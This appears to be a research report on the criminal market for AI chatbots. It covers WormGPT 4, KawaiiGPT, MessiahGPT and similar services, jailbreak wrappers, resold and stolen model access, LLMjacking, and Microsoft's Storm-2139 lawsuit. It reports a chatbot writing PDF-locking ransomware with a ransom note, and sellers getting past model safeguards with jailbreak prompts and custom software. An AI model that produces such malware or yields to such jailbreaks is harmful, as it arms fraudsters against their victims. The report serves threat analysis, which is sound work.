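Unit 42 tested two chatbots that it describes as purpose-built for attacks, but it didn't establish what either runs on. One is another WormGPT, called WormGPT 4 on its Telegram channel. Sales began around 27 September 2025, at $50 a month, $110 for three months, $175 a year or $220 for lifetime access, and buyers could also get the source code. When Unit 42 asked for a program to lock all the PDF files on a Windows computer, the chatbot wrote a working one, along with a ransom note.

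The test shows that WormGPT 4 complies with such requests, but both a jailbroken model and an uncensored one would do that. Its developers neither confirm nor deny using a jailbreak. The lifetime price is odd for a wrapper, because a seller who pays an AI company for every token would lose money on a heavy user. That may mean the backend is cheap to run, the seller uses stolen access, or the seller doesn't expect to be around for long.

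The other chatbot, KawaiiGPT, is free. Unit 42 first identified it in July 2025 on the code-sharing site GitHub and could usually install it in under five minutes. Its developer says it is a custom model, not a jailbreak. But a program that installs this quickly on most Linux machines probably sends its requests to a model elsewhere, and a post by the developer mentioned running expenses and work involving Grok and Claude. This evidence suggests that KawaiiGPT is a wrapper around an existing model but doesn't prove it.

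MessiahGPT's operator makes the most ambitious claims. *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the security company Trellix found the service openly advertised on BreachForums, with its own website and Telegram community. According to Red Sky Alliance, the operator claims to have trained the model from scratch on material including dark web archives and leaked documents, and says it has 128 experts, 16 of which process each token.

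Trellix could not verify any of these claims. The precise numbers are weak evidence, since anyone could copy them from the description of a real model. Investigators have not confirmed that any of the newer services trained its own large model, so these services are much more likely to be altered open-weight models or wrappers.

### How many are wrappers?

| Service | Date | Backend | Route | Price | Evidence for the backend |
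|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT variant | October 2024 | Mixtral | Open-weight model with an added prompt | Amount not reported | Fairly good: leaked prompt names the model |
| Xanthorox | October 2024 | Google's Gemini, at least in part | Wrapper | $300 a month | Strong: Google confirmed access; the version is uncertain |
| WormGPT variant | February 2025 | Grok | Wrapper | Not reported | Limited: mostly the chatbot's own answer |
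| KawaiiGPT | July 2025 | Unknown | Possibly a wrapper | Free | Indirect clues only |
| WormGPT 4 | September 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | $50 a month to $220 for life | None |
| Kriminal | August 2026 | Mainly Grok | Wrapper | Free tier; $12.99 to $99 a month | Strong: suppliers listed in the site's code |
| MessiahGPT | August 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Not reported | None: seller's claims only |
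| Luciferus | August 2026 | Possibly Qwen | Probably a hosted uncensored model | $35 to $75 on the forum, $22 to $47.14 on its website | Weak: Sophos has low confidence |
| Service with leaked code | December 2026 | Mistral | Open-weight model with an added prompt and invented features | $60 to $700 for services of this kind | Strong: source code |

The dates are when the service was announced, or when researchers reported on it if that is all they gave.

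Of these nine services, three are wrappers, three probably run on open-weight models, and what the other three run on is unknown. Adding the 14 from *Malla* brings the total to 23. Nine sent requests to a commercial model, four used or probably used an open-weight model, and two consisted of jailbreak prompts. The researchers never got a working copy of five others, and the remaining three are the unknown ones.

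Of the 13 services with a known or suspected backend model, nine (about 70%) relied on a commercial one. Five of those nine, or about 40% of the 13, were jailbreak wrappers in the strict sense. Of the other four, the three Davinci services needed no jailbreak, and the researchers list BadGPT as using GPT-3.5 with its safeguards in place.

These percentages describe only the cases that investigators examined, and can't be applied to the whole market. Researchers tend to pick services that advertise widely or are already notorious. Sellers who screen their customers, as DarkBERT's did, are harder to study, and researchers may never learn of those who deal only with people they know. Source code provides the best evidence, but it comes disproportionately from careless operators.

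Wrappers are also easier to identify. A wrapper depends on an outside company, whose name may appear in code or traffic and which can confirm what happened. A seller who runs an altered model on a private server has no such supplier, which is partly why the evidence about Luciferus is so thin. Open-weight models may therefore be more common than these cases suggest.

Fakes are probably undercounted as well. A security company that pays for a chatbot and receives nothing has little to publish, while a working criminal chatbot makes a good report and helps sell security products. The best available figure comes from the Indiana researchers, who paid for ten services and received nothing from three. That figure depends on which sellers they approached in 2023 and leaves out services that delivered a chatbot without the features the buyer had paid for.

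## Where do sellers get access to commercial models?

The seller of a jailbreak wrapper needs an account with an AI company, or with someone who already has one, and must replace it if it closes. The sources of access differ in who pays for the model and who might notice the abuse.

| Source of access | Who pays | Who can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Account opened under false details | The seller, or a company that gave away free credit | The AI company, which sees the requests under an invented name |
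| Intermediary that routes requests to many models | The seller | The intermediary; the AI company may see only the intermediary's account |
| Resold or stolen subscription | The real subscriber, or the AI company if the plan has a flat fee | The AI company, and sometimes the subscriber |
| Stolen key or cloud credentials | The victim | The AI or cloud company, which sees an established customer; the victim, when the bill arrives |

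### Invented customers and free credit

The simplest way to get access is to pay the AI company, as Kriminal's operators appear to do for their main model. If they sign up under false details and the company bans them, they lose only their remaining balance and have to sign up again.

Sellers can get access more cheaply by using free credit. *Free tokens for sale*, by Okta, which sells login security, examines Poison Claude, a reseller that offers Anthropic's models at 5% to 15% of the official price per token. The reseller says on its website that it pools accounts with bonus credit, such as the $100 Amazon gives new cloud customers, and spreads its own customers' requests across them. Okta thinks the accounts probably come from fraudulent sign-ups.

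At those prices, $100 of credit sells for only $5 to $15, so sellers profit only if an account costs them less than that, which favors automation. At one AI video company that offers free trials, Okta counted more than 105,000 sign-up attempts, probably by bots, from 251 internet addresses.

Startup credit is worth far more per account. Google offers AI startups up to $350,000 and Anthropic up to $100,000. Another reseller, Ecomagent, attributes its low prices to startup credit. A sample reply in Ecomagent's documentation contained an identifier typical of Google's cloud, but the replies in Okta's own test did not.

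Both resellers accidentally exposed their customer numbers. Poison Claude had 881 users, 872 of them active, and Ecomagent had fewer than 1,000. These figures come from the operators' own systems, so they are better evidence than an advertisement, but they don't show how many of the users are criminals. Many people buy such access because they live in China, where American AI companies don't sell their leading models. Okta found that Chinese-language resellers seem to outnumber English-language criminal ones and to be much larger.

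### Intermediaries, and models that are not what they seem

Some lawful companies route requests to many models through one account and one bill. Kriminal uses one of these companies for its secondary models. Routing appeals to wrapper sellers because they can switch models when one starts refusing requests or an account closes. The seller pays like any other customer, and the routing company can close the account if it notices the abuse.

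Other intermediaries don't disclose where they send requests. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls these services "shadow APIs". They sell access to well-known models using their own credentials, including in countries where the AI company doesn't offer it. The researchers found 17 of them, which had been used in 187 academic papers. Individuals who gave no clear identity ran 15 of the 17, and four had closed by the time of writing.

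The researchers then compared three of the services with the official ones. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% correctly through Google and only about 37% through each shadow API. They also fingerprinted the models by sending them specially chosen questions and comparing their answers with those of known models. Of the 24 connections they tested, 11 failed the check, and three more differed substantially from the official model.

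A failed check shows that the answers differ from the official model's, but not why. The researchers count a failure as evidence of substitution only when the fingerprint matches another specific model, as it did in some cases. They also chose services popular with academics, so the failure rate may not hold for criminal resellers, who have even less reason to be honest.

Someone selling a wrapper who buys from such a service may not know which model is behind it. A jailbreak prompt written for one model might then go to another that refuses more or fewer requests. In the researchers' safety tests, answers through shadow APIs ranged from somewhat less harmful than the official model's to nearly twice as harmful. The uncertainty about the model also means that a supplier's name in a criminal chatbot's source code doesn't prove that the supplier delivered the model it advertised.

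### Resold subscriptions and stolen logins

A buyer can also get the login to somebody's ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini account instead of using a relay. Axios' *AI accounts become the new attack surface* (2026) reported in August that hackers were increasingly trading logins stolen from legitimate users. Much of the supply comes from infostealers, programs that copy saved passwords and session tokens from infected computers. A session token is data that keeps a browser logged in, so someone who copies it may be able to enter the account without a password.

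In *Signing in without actually signing in*, Okta analyzed files taken from 5,871 infected computers and released free on Telegram in August 2026. Sellers of such files give some away to attract subscribers. Okta concluded that most of the machines held AI-related tokens, but its count includes general Google and Microsoft logins, which also open email and other services. Anthropic's tokens, a better guide to AI access, turned up on 404 machines, or about 7%, and 164 of the 561 tokens had not expired. Some of those might still have failed, since companies can end a session early or restrict where it works. The files also contained 24 working API keys for AI services.

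Google's researchers found dark web markets selling access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%, according to 凤凰网's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026). At the largest discount, a $200 monthly subscription would cost $6. The article is a Chinese summary of an interview that John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, gave the Financial Times in September 2026.

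AI companies look for abuse and ban accounts, so some sellers offer "guaranteed access" and replace banned accounts for free. If accounts last a week on average, a month of guaranteed access takes about four of them. A seller charging $6 for that month makes money only if each account costs less than $1.50, which is possible with stolen logins.

The 97% discount is the largest that Google's researchers found. Okta puts the usual range at 70% to 90%, and Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* describes a storefront that sold access to more than 30 AI providers at 40% to 60% below the official price. The technology news site Techzine reports that, according to Google's team, average prices per account doubled during 2026, though a doubled price can still be far below the official one.

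Sellers may lie about how reliable an account is. Okta contacted a seller who wanted $40 for a newly created account at the AI video company. The seller justified the price by saying that a stolen account was more likely to be shut down, and said the new account would become a paid membership when the trial ended. The membership claim was false, and the seller had already been banned from BreachForums for cheating customers.

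### LLMjacking

Stolen keys and cloud credentials can give a seller much more capacity than a personal subscription. Many companies reach AI models through a cloud provider, which bills them for usage. Using stolen credentials to run models at the victim's expense, or to resell the access, is called LLMjacking. The security company Sysdig traces the first documented attacks to mid-2024 and compares them to cryptojacking, in which criminals use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

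Attackers find credentials that companies have left in public code by mistake, trick employees into handing them over, or take them from infected machines. They then check that the credentials work and either use or sell them. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes an operation in which separate groups found exposed systems, tested them and sold the access. Decoy systems set up by the security company Pillar recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. Because these sessions targeted decoys, they show how actively attackers were searching but not how much access they stole.

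Google published its own account in November, *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026), which draws on cases that Mandiant, its incident response business, handled for victims. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Google's main figures of more than $100,000 in charges in a single day and totals of up to $1 million at some organizations before anyone cut off the access. Google also saw thieves break in while separate resellers, which it calls "LLM Mixers", pooled the stolen access behind a single gateway.

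The victim pays, but may be slow to notice. Sugue (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* that in several of the cases, the victim had never turned on the cloud provider's AI services until the attackers did. Nobody had a reason to watch that part of the bill. One attacker kept creating and deleting short-lived accounts inside the victim's system while monitoring how much the victim owed. The AI company sees requests from an established business whose usage might plausibly be growing.

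Attackers can also use stolen access very quickly. CrowdStrike, another security company, found a case with nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes (Shivam, 2026, *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*). A company that relied on its monthly bill to spot this would find out far too late.

These are extreme cases. Duggan (2026) points out in *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking* that Google didn't report the number of incidents, the number of victims or the total loss, so the figures can't be used to estimate the size of the market.

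Some attackers steal computing power instead of access to a model, which also saves them from paying for hardware. Hultquist told the Financial Times that criminal and state-backed groups break into companies' cloud servers and install their own models there. Techzine names one group, linked to China, that runs open-weight models on compromised machines to avoid the monitoring on commercial APIs.

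### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

A model can still refuse requests from someone using stolen access. The group Microsoft calls Storm-2139 allegedly sold stolen access together with a way around the safeguards, and the resulting lawsuit is unusually well documented.

According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, members of the network collected exposed customer credentials from public sources and used them to get into accounts with AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. They changed what the services would do and resold access with instructions for making harmful images. Buyers used this access to make sexual images of celebrities without their consent, among other things.

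According to Malpedia, a database of malware and the groups behind it, the stolen credentials were API keys and the images came from OpenAI's DALL-E. The group sent requests through its own relay and used custom software to get past Microsoft's safeguards. The service worked much like a text wrapper, except that it produced images and the victims paid for them.

Microsoft divides the network into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted them and sold them at different service levels; and users. In December 2024 the company sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, which let it seize a website the operation relied on. After the filings became public in January 2025, members began guessing at one another's identities and blaming each other, and some posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers.

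An anonymous email to those lawyers alleged that one relay had more than 3,500 users and that its operators might be stealing millions from Azure. The writer was accusing other people in the same trade, so the numbers are weak evidence, but they suggest a business much larger than Poison Claude.

In February 2025 Microsoft amended its complaint to name four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It withheld the names of two people it had identified in the United States to protect possible criminal investigations. Microsoft said it was preparing to refer the matter to law enforcement in the United States and abroad. The claims against the four are Microsoft's allegations, and it is unclear whether any court has since ruled on them.

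### How stolen access changes a seller's costs

Suppose a subscriber pays $60 a month and uses $200 worth of tokens. At the official price, the seller loses $140. With access bought at a 90% discount, the tokens cost $20 and the seller makes $40. With a stolen key, the seller makes $60 minus whatever the thief charged for the key.

This is why an unlimited plan can make sense for a reseller with stolen access. Jet Night, one of the resellers in Google's report, advertised one for about $60 a month, while Duggan puts comparable legitimate plans at $100 to $250. Jet Night left one victim with a bill of almost $1 million. At $60 each, it would have needed to sell about 16,700 monthly subscriptions to cover that.

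Free tokens also make a jailbreak cheaper to run. A seller with a stolen key can afford a longer hidden prompt, or more retries after a refusal, than one who pays by the token.

But the seller needs a constant supply of new keys, because victims eventually notice and revoke the old ones. Jet Night has posted outage notices on its Telegram channel. Reselling stolen access is also plainly a crime, whereas reselling legitimately bought access may only break the AI company's terms.

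Anyone who runs a relay can read the prompts and answers that pass through it, so a criminal who uses one to hide from the AI company leaves a record with the seller. Okta, citing the newsletter ChinaTalk, notes that selling these prompts and answers is an important extra source of income for some Chinese resellers.

### Why many buyers don't need a jailbreak

Most of the resellers described here sell only access, so the model still refuses whatever it would refuse for anyone else. That is enough for many criminals. Alexander Feick of the security company eSentire says in its *Hackers are celebrating holidays big this year* that "a lot of hacker crews just want LLM tools". Rapid7 lists translating messages to victims, debugging code and sorting stolen data among the routine jobs criminals give to AI. A model is unlikely to refuse to translate a letter or fix a bug, since millions of honest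 customers ask for the same thing.

These buyers may want a stolen account because it is cheap, it isn't in their name, or they can't open their own. The security company Flare notes, in an analysis reposted by Fixed Intel, that people in Russia, Iran and North Korea may be unable to register or to pay with a local card. In some of the advertisements Flare examined, sellers also promise "fewer restrictions", a claim Flare considers often exaggerated. A stolen login doesn't change the model. At most, an account in good standing might avoid the stricter settings that OpenAI applies to customers it considers risky.

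Sellers can also build access into another product. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* that the security company Bitsight found stolen keys powering an autonomous hacking tool on sale in criminal forums. The buyer of such a tool may never choose a model or write a prompt.

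## Do criminals prefer the packaged version, and why do some pay for it?

People who discuss AI on hacking forums mostly discuss ordinary commercial models, and many of those who mention a criminal chatbot are asking whether it is real. The number of criminal chatbots on sale does not show how many criminals want one. A minority do pay, probably to save time and effort or to keep their own names off an account.

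### What people on the forums discuss

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) is the largest study of the question. The researchers searched the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of cybercrime forum posts for AI-related terms and kept 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 2025. They used software to track topics over time, and two of them read 3,203 of the threads closely.

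Until late 2024, sellers advertised new criminal chatbots on most of the major forums. Many people responded by asking for free access. Few described using a chatbot, and those who had tried one often complained that its code did not work unless an expert guided it. The researchers found no significant evidence that beginners had learned to hack or built working tools with these products.

Talk of criminal chatbots has declined since early 2024, and talk of jailbreaking mainstream models has largely replaced it. From late 2024 onward, forum users complained about jailbreaks too, saying they were hard to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week. Some turned to jailbreaking open-weight models on their own computers. Those jailbreaks keep working because nobody updates the model, but the users found these models slow and much less useful.

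Programmers who used AI for ordinary programming got the most out of it, and that work seldom requires a jailbreak. Beginners had less use for AI because the forums are full of ready-made scripts and malware, some of it free once it has become less effective. A criminal chatbot therefore competes with malware that others have already written and tested.

Even people claiming to be the developers of a GPT-J-based product, presumably WormGPT, wrote that anyone could get equal or better results from a jailbroken ChatGPT.

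Hughes and colleagues revised the paper in August 2026 and added data up to 10 July. In the first half of the year, forum users adopted Claude on a large scale, mostly for the ordinary programming that a criminal business needs. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. Jailbreaks became more elaborate, and more scammers offered Claude access they did not have.

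The update is weaker evidence than the original study and a poor guide to how many people were buying criminal chatbots in 2026. The researchers read 575 threads for it, 548 of which a language model had picked out as relevant to AI-assisted programming. In the original study, they found that threads chosen this way gave a misleading picture when used alone, and balanced them with 600 chosen at random or by topic.

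A smaller study, *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (2026), covers some forums that are harder to get into. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette worked with the security company Flare, whose software collects posts from 170 forums. They used Flare's search tool to look for discussions of malicious uses of AI between January and July 2025. The search returned 12,707 threads, and they kept 163 from 21 forums after checking the summaries.

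Of these, 61 threads named legal AI products. ChatGPT came up in 52.5% of them, the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek in 27.9% and Claude in 19.7%. In another count, 50 threads named criminal products. By number of threads alone, criminal products attracted almost as much discussion as legal ones.

Some forum posts are skeptical of these products. On XSS, a Russian-language forum, one user had seen news stories about GhostGPT but could not find it, and wondered whether it existed. Another answered that it was a jailbroken ChatGPT behind a Telegram bot. Someone looking for DarkGPT was told it sounded like marketing to attract newcomers. A user of the darknet forum Dread told others to avoid FraudGPT and WormGPT, calling them scams, and described the original WormGPT as "a middleman between the real chatgpt and the client".

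The 50 threads named 27 different criminal products, and only six appeared in more than two threads. In a market this scattered, few sellers can build a reputation. Dupont and colleagues concluded that criminal use of AI was still at the stage of experimental curiosity in the first half of 2025, and that many of the purpose-built tools were low-value or outright scams.

Because the researchers selected threads about AI, their percentages don't show how much criminals talk about it in general. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) found AI terms in 0.30% of the 373,024 posts and comments they collected from nine fraud-related communities on Dread, dating from February 2018 to January 2026. That figure understates recent interest, since the data begin almost five years before ChatGPT, but the share is still small.

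There were 375 matches for ChatGPT's name and 109 for the names of five criminal chatbots combined. The search terms left out DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral, as well as newer criminal services such as Xanthorox, so these figures undercount both kinds of product. The hacking community produced 62% of the posts and comments about AI, and the money-laundering community produced five in eight years.

### What security companies report

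Security companies describe a livelier market. Group-IB, a cybercrime investigation company in Singapore, reports at least three active sellers of criminal language models, which charge $30 to $200 a month and have more than 1,000 users between them. It says these sellers offer pricing tiers and customer support, much like legitimate software companies.

Group-IB does not explain in its announcement how it counted users, and a "user" may not be a paying customer. Roughly one in twenty of the people who registered for the Russian service with the leaked code had paid (about 200 of more than 4,000). The sellers would take in $30,000 to $200,000 a month if all of Group-IB's 1,000 users paid, but $1,500 to $10,000 if one in twenty did.

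Even 1,000 paying customers would be a small share of the potential market. The nine Dread communities alone had 50,761 accounts, though one person can have several and many account holders may never have committed a crime.

In its June 2026 report *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums*, the security company ReliaQuest agreed with the academic studies that criminals were talking less about branded chatbots such as FraudGPT. But it thought they increasingly preferred uncensored open-weight models, including versions of Qwen and Mistral. Forum users explained that these models behave predictably, can run privately on the user's own machine, and don't depend on an AI company keeping an account open. Some threads exist only to list and rank the models.

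This seems to conflict with the Cambridge study, in which users complained about local models and moved to Claude. Dupont and colleagues found both opinions of local models in 2025. One user recommended running DeepSeek offline "with no moral constraints", while another scoffed that a "hobby AI" on a gaming computer would never match a commercial model.

The findings may be consistent if people use different models for different jobs. Someone can write a website with Claude, which has no reason to refuse, and switch to an uncensored model for the phishing email. ReliaQuest also cites selected posts and gives no count, so its account shows that some criminals prefer uncensored models but not how many.

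ReliaQuest also found demand for accounts with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work, which some AI companies give to verified security teams. One seller offered such accounts for $140, then raised the price to as much as $600, citing high demand. A forum user claimed to have paid $500 for one. ReliaQuest could not fully verify these claims, but the asking prices are well above those of most criminal chatbots. Some buyers who are serious about hacking apparently want a strong model with officially loosened restrictions.

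The most recent evidence comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency warned that AI was making attackers faster and more persistent and lowering their costs. It attributed these advantages largely to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An attacker who can combine these has little need for a criminal chatbot. But the agency was describing break-ins, and a romance scammer might choose differently.

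### What each kind of evidence leaves out

Forum posts record what people say in public, which may differ from what they do. A decline in talk is especially hard to interpret. Hughes and colleagues interpret the decline in talk about criminal chatbots as disappointment, but they also saw a decline in discussions of using AI to mass-produce web articles, which they suggest reflects success, because people stop trading tips once a method works.

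The two declines look alike in the counts but differ in what people wrote. The article writers had shared methods and reported results, while the chatbot threads were mostly requests for free access, speculation and complaints. The researchers also expected a useful product to inspire guides and add-ons, and they found almost none. Their interpretation is reasonable, but it depends on their judgment of the posts.

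They also studied only forums that anyone can join. Many packaged services sell through Telegram, and professional groups may discuss their tools only in private. Dupont and colleagues had access to some closed forums, but they warn that skilled criminals may keep their best methods to themselves. They also warn that an unknown number of posts come from undercover investigators.

Customer counts can also be too high. A seller may inflate its own number, and an outsider's may include trial users, lapsed subscribers and people with two accounts. Advertisements are an even worse measure, because they can stay up after a service has closed. In Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, Dupont said that the share of criminal products advertised as using AI would be worth tracking, but that "advertising does not mean adoption".

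Sales records would be better evidence, but they are rare, and even the records of payments to WormGPT don't show how many buyers used the chatbot more than once.

Despite these gaps, the finding that criminals have limited enthusiasm for branded criminal chatbots is fairly secure. Two academic studies using different data reached it, as did a security company with an interest in alarming its customers. The size of the paying minority is much less certain, because the available subscriber counts range from the hundreds to a little over a thousand and nobody has counted the customers of most services.

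### Paying for support

Criminals have long paid others to handle the technical work. Hughes and colleagues recount that the small hacking communities of the 1980s and early 1990s mostly built their own tools. Later, skilled members sold tools to people who struggled to set them up, and a second trade developed in supporting those customers. Eventually producers found it more profitable to run the tools themselves and sell access with support included, which is called cybercrime-as-a-service. Someone who wants to knock a website offline, for example, can rent an attack without knowing how to control the thousands of machines that carry it out.

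Jailbreaks suit this business model because they stop working so often. Suppose a jailbreak lasts a week and finding another takes an hour. If 200 people each find their own, they spend a total of 800 hours a month, while one seller who does it for all of them spends four. A wrapper needs a jailbreak that works for many kinds of request, which takes longer to find, but even if the seller spent 50 times as long on each one, the total work would still fall by three-quarters.

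The same applies to an uncensored model on the seller's server. The seller chooses a version that works, rents the hardware and keeps it running. There is evidence that people will pay for this help. One Dread user offered $120 an hour to anyone who could recommend an AI for illegal questions and help set it up, and at least two people volunteered. Sophos' *AI in the underground* reports that since January 2026 its researchers have seen more offers to hire or partner with specialists who can put AI to use for others.

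Customers may also pay to avoid having an account with the AI company. Dupont and colleagues found that forum users generally agreed that OpenAI and Anthropic actively cooperate with the police. A wrapper's customer gives the AI company no name, phone number or bank card. Paying in cryptocurrency also keeps the purchase off a bank statement, but it isn't necessarily anonymous. Many cryptocurrencies record every payment on a public ledger, which is how researchers added up WormGPT's income.

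Some services include tools that a bare model lacks. Kriminal sells web search and files on potential targets along with its chatbot. A seller on the Exploit forum offered an AI phone caller that would speak to victims in several languages and pass them to a human accomplice, using a script adapted to each customer's fraud. ReliaQuest found a developer charging from $1,500 to more than $8,000 for custom AI systems. Buyers of these products pay mainly for someone to connect a model to telephones, websites and stolen data, and might pay for that even if no model refused a request.

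Others sell the finished result. Hughes and colleagues quote a 2023 advertisement for fake nude images of real women at $1 each, with discounts for larger orders. They take the apparent popularity of such services as a sign that safeguards were stopping many people from making the images themselves. They suggest tracking the price over time to see whether safeguards are getting stronger or weaker.

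A few purchases may have little to do with what the chatbot produces. Hughes and colleagues note that newcomers to hacking forums have always bought minor criminal services and gadgets to take part in the culture, and they think much of the interest in criminal chatbots is similar. People enjoy seeing a machine talk about forbidden subjects and post the conversations for others, even when the answers are too general to use.

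### What a month costs

Whether a subscription is worth the money depends on the value of the buyer's time. The total cost of a month is the money spent plus the hours of work times the value of an hour.

The comparison below uses WormGPT 4's monthly price of $50 and the $168 monthly cost of renting a graphics card, given earlier. The hours are assumptions. Choosing, paying for and testing a subscription takes one hour. Installing an uncensored model and getting it to work takes six. A free jailbreak lasts a week, so the user needs four a month and spends an hour finding each.

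| Way of getting answers | Money | Time in the first month | Total at $5 an hour | Total at $20 an hour | Total at $120 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription | $50 | 1 hour | $55 | $70 | $170 |
| Uncensored model on a rented machine | $168 | 6 hours | $198 | $288 | $888 |
| Small uncensored model on the user's own computer | $0 | 6 hours | $30 | $120 | $720 |
| Free jailbreaks on a free commercial account | $0 | 4 hours | $20 | $80 | $480 |

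For a teenager with time to spare, free jailbreaks are the cheapest option. The $50 subscription becomes cheaper if the user's time is worth more than about $17 an hour, because 50 + *h* is then less than 4*h*. ReliaQuest found a WormGPT copycat at $15 a month, which lowers the threshold to $5. If jailbreaks last only three days, the user needs ten a month, and the $50 subscription is cheaper above about $5.60 an hour.

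The subscription loses much of its advantage over time, because a model on the user's own computer needs little work once it is running. If that upkeep and each further month of the subscription both take an hour a month, then at $20 an hour both options have cost $140 by the end of the second month, and the user's own model is cheaper after that. This assumes that the user already owns a suitable computer, can complete the installation and accepts a small model. The rented machine is the most expensive option in every column, but it is private and can run a better model.

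The table treats all four options as equally good and reliable. It also leaves out asking an ordinary chatbot for something it won't refuse, which seems to be what forum users do most often.

### Reasons not to buy

Fraud by sellers raises the average cost of a working subscription. *Malla* reports paying for ten services and receiving nothing from three. If a buyer faces the same odds with every purchase, getting one working subscription takes 1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.4 attempts on average. A $50 subscription then costs about $71 and takes 1.4 hours to get, so it beats free jailbreaks only if the buyer's time is worth more than about $28 an hour, up from $17 without fraud.

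Buyers also have to trust the seller with what they type, which may include victims' names and stolen data. Members of the forums that Dupont and colleagues studied worried that a criminal AI service might be a police trap or steal from its customers. One Exploit user objected to the price of an AI calling tool and pointed out that its seller could have every password it collected sent to himself.

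Many services don't last. *Malla* obtained nine in 2023, and only four still worked in March 2024. This makes long subscriptions risky. WormGPT 4 costs $50 a month or $220 for life, so the lifetime plan saves money only if the service lasts into the fifth month after purchase.

The same money can also buy access to a better model. In June 2025 a seller on Exploit offered accounts with Google's top AI subscription for $80 each, when the subscription normally cost $250 a month. Such an account may be stolen or soon banned, but it would be much better than a typical criminal chatbot for work that needs no jailbreak.

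### Can buyers tell what they are getting?

Dishonest sellers were cheating criminals long before AI tools were for sale. In *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, Herley and Florêncio (2009) studied the chat channels where criminals then traded stolen card numbers and hacking tools. Buyers could not check quality in advance, and swindlers known as rippers took payment and delivered nothing. Herley and Florêncio argued that these channels were a "market for lemons", the economist George Akerlof's term for a market where bad products drive out good ones because only the sellers can tell them apart.

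Their numerical example shows how such a market can collapse. Suppose a product's quality *q* is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. A seller will accept any price above *q*, and a buyer would pay up to 1.5*q*. If everyone could observe the quality, every product would sell.

Now suppose only the sellers know the quality of their products, and the going price is 0.60. Anyone with a product better than 0.60 refuses to sell, so the products on offer have an average quality of 0.30. A buyer values that average at 1.5 × 0.30 = 0.45, which is less than the price. At any other price *p*, the average quality on offer is *p*/2, which is worth only 0.75*p* to a buyer, so nobody buys.

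Real criminal markets don't disappear completely. Herley and Florêncio describe rippers as a tax on every deal, because buyers lower their offers to allow for the chance of being cheated. People with reliable partners avoid the tax by dealing with them repeatedly, which leaves open channels to newcomers, people without connections and the rippers who prey on them. Adding up the asking prices in open advertisements therefore greatly exaggerates how much money changes hands.

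Much of this fits criminal chatbots. Sellers know which model they are running, but buyers usually don't, and any seller can easily claim to have built a custom one. The advertisements seem aimed largely at newcomers, and more experienced forum users warn others away.

Unlike a stolen card number, a chatbot can be tried without being used up. Kriminal has a limited free tier, KawaiiGPT is free, and two of the nine services in *Malla* came as free trial copies. A trial quickly shows whether the product exists and whether it refuses requests. A fraudster can also read a sample phishing email and judge whether it is convincing. For someone who wants only scam letters, a trial may reveal most of what matters, and the argument that the market must collapse no longer applies.

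A trial is less helpful to someone who wants malware, because the buyers who most need the service are the least able to judge the code. Buyers also can't learn from a trial whether the seller keeps copies of their conversations or whether the service will exist next month. The seller could also switch to a cheaper model after the customer pays. Zhang and colleagues found signs of such substitution among resellers of mainstream models.

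Monthly billing limits a buyer's losses, because a dissatisfied customer can leave after one payment. It also gives the seller a reason to keep the service working, as long as future payments are worth more than the seller could gain by cheating now. That reason is weak for a seller who expects to lose access to the model soon, and a lifetime subscription removes it.

Forums offer buyers some protection. The Dread user who offered $120 an hour wanted to pay through escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the work is done. Some forums also rate sellers and settle disputes. Sophos describes the seller of a tool called Apex AI, who had received good reviews as well as formal complaints, all apparently resolved. But Sophos also saw two sellers of AI access, both new to the forums, quickly win endorsements from other accounts. A buyer can't easily tell whether such praise comes from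 satisfied customers or the seller's friends. Escrow protects buyers only until delivery, so it doesn't help if the seller delivers a working chatbot and disappears six weeks later.

If Herley and Florêncio are right about who trades in the open, the best criminal AI services may not be on public forums. A competent seller with regular customers has little need to advertise to strangers, some of whom are investigators. DarkBERT's seller refused to deal with the *Malla* researchers after they asked too many questions, although the seller may equally have had no product to show them.

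## Does resale make the threat worse?

A criminal chatbot can have hundreds of paying customers and still add little crime, if those customers would have done the same things without it. To judge the effect of resale, it helps to split expected harm into four factors:

expected harm = *N* × *A* × *P* × *D*

*N* is the number of people using a product, *A* is the number of attacks each person attempts, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *D* is the average damage from a successful attempt.

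A hypothetical service has 200 subscribers who each attempt 12 frauds a month. If 1% of the attempts succeed and each success costs a victim $1,000, the subscribers do 200 × 12 × 0.01 × $1,000 = $24,000 of harm a month. In this example, 20 of them would have given up without the service. The other 180 would have used free chatbots, which take more effort and leave time for only ten attempts each. They would have done $18,000 of harm, so the service is responsible for the remaining $6,000, a quarter of the total.

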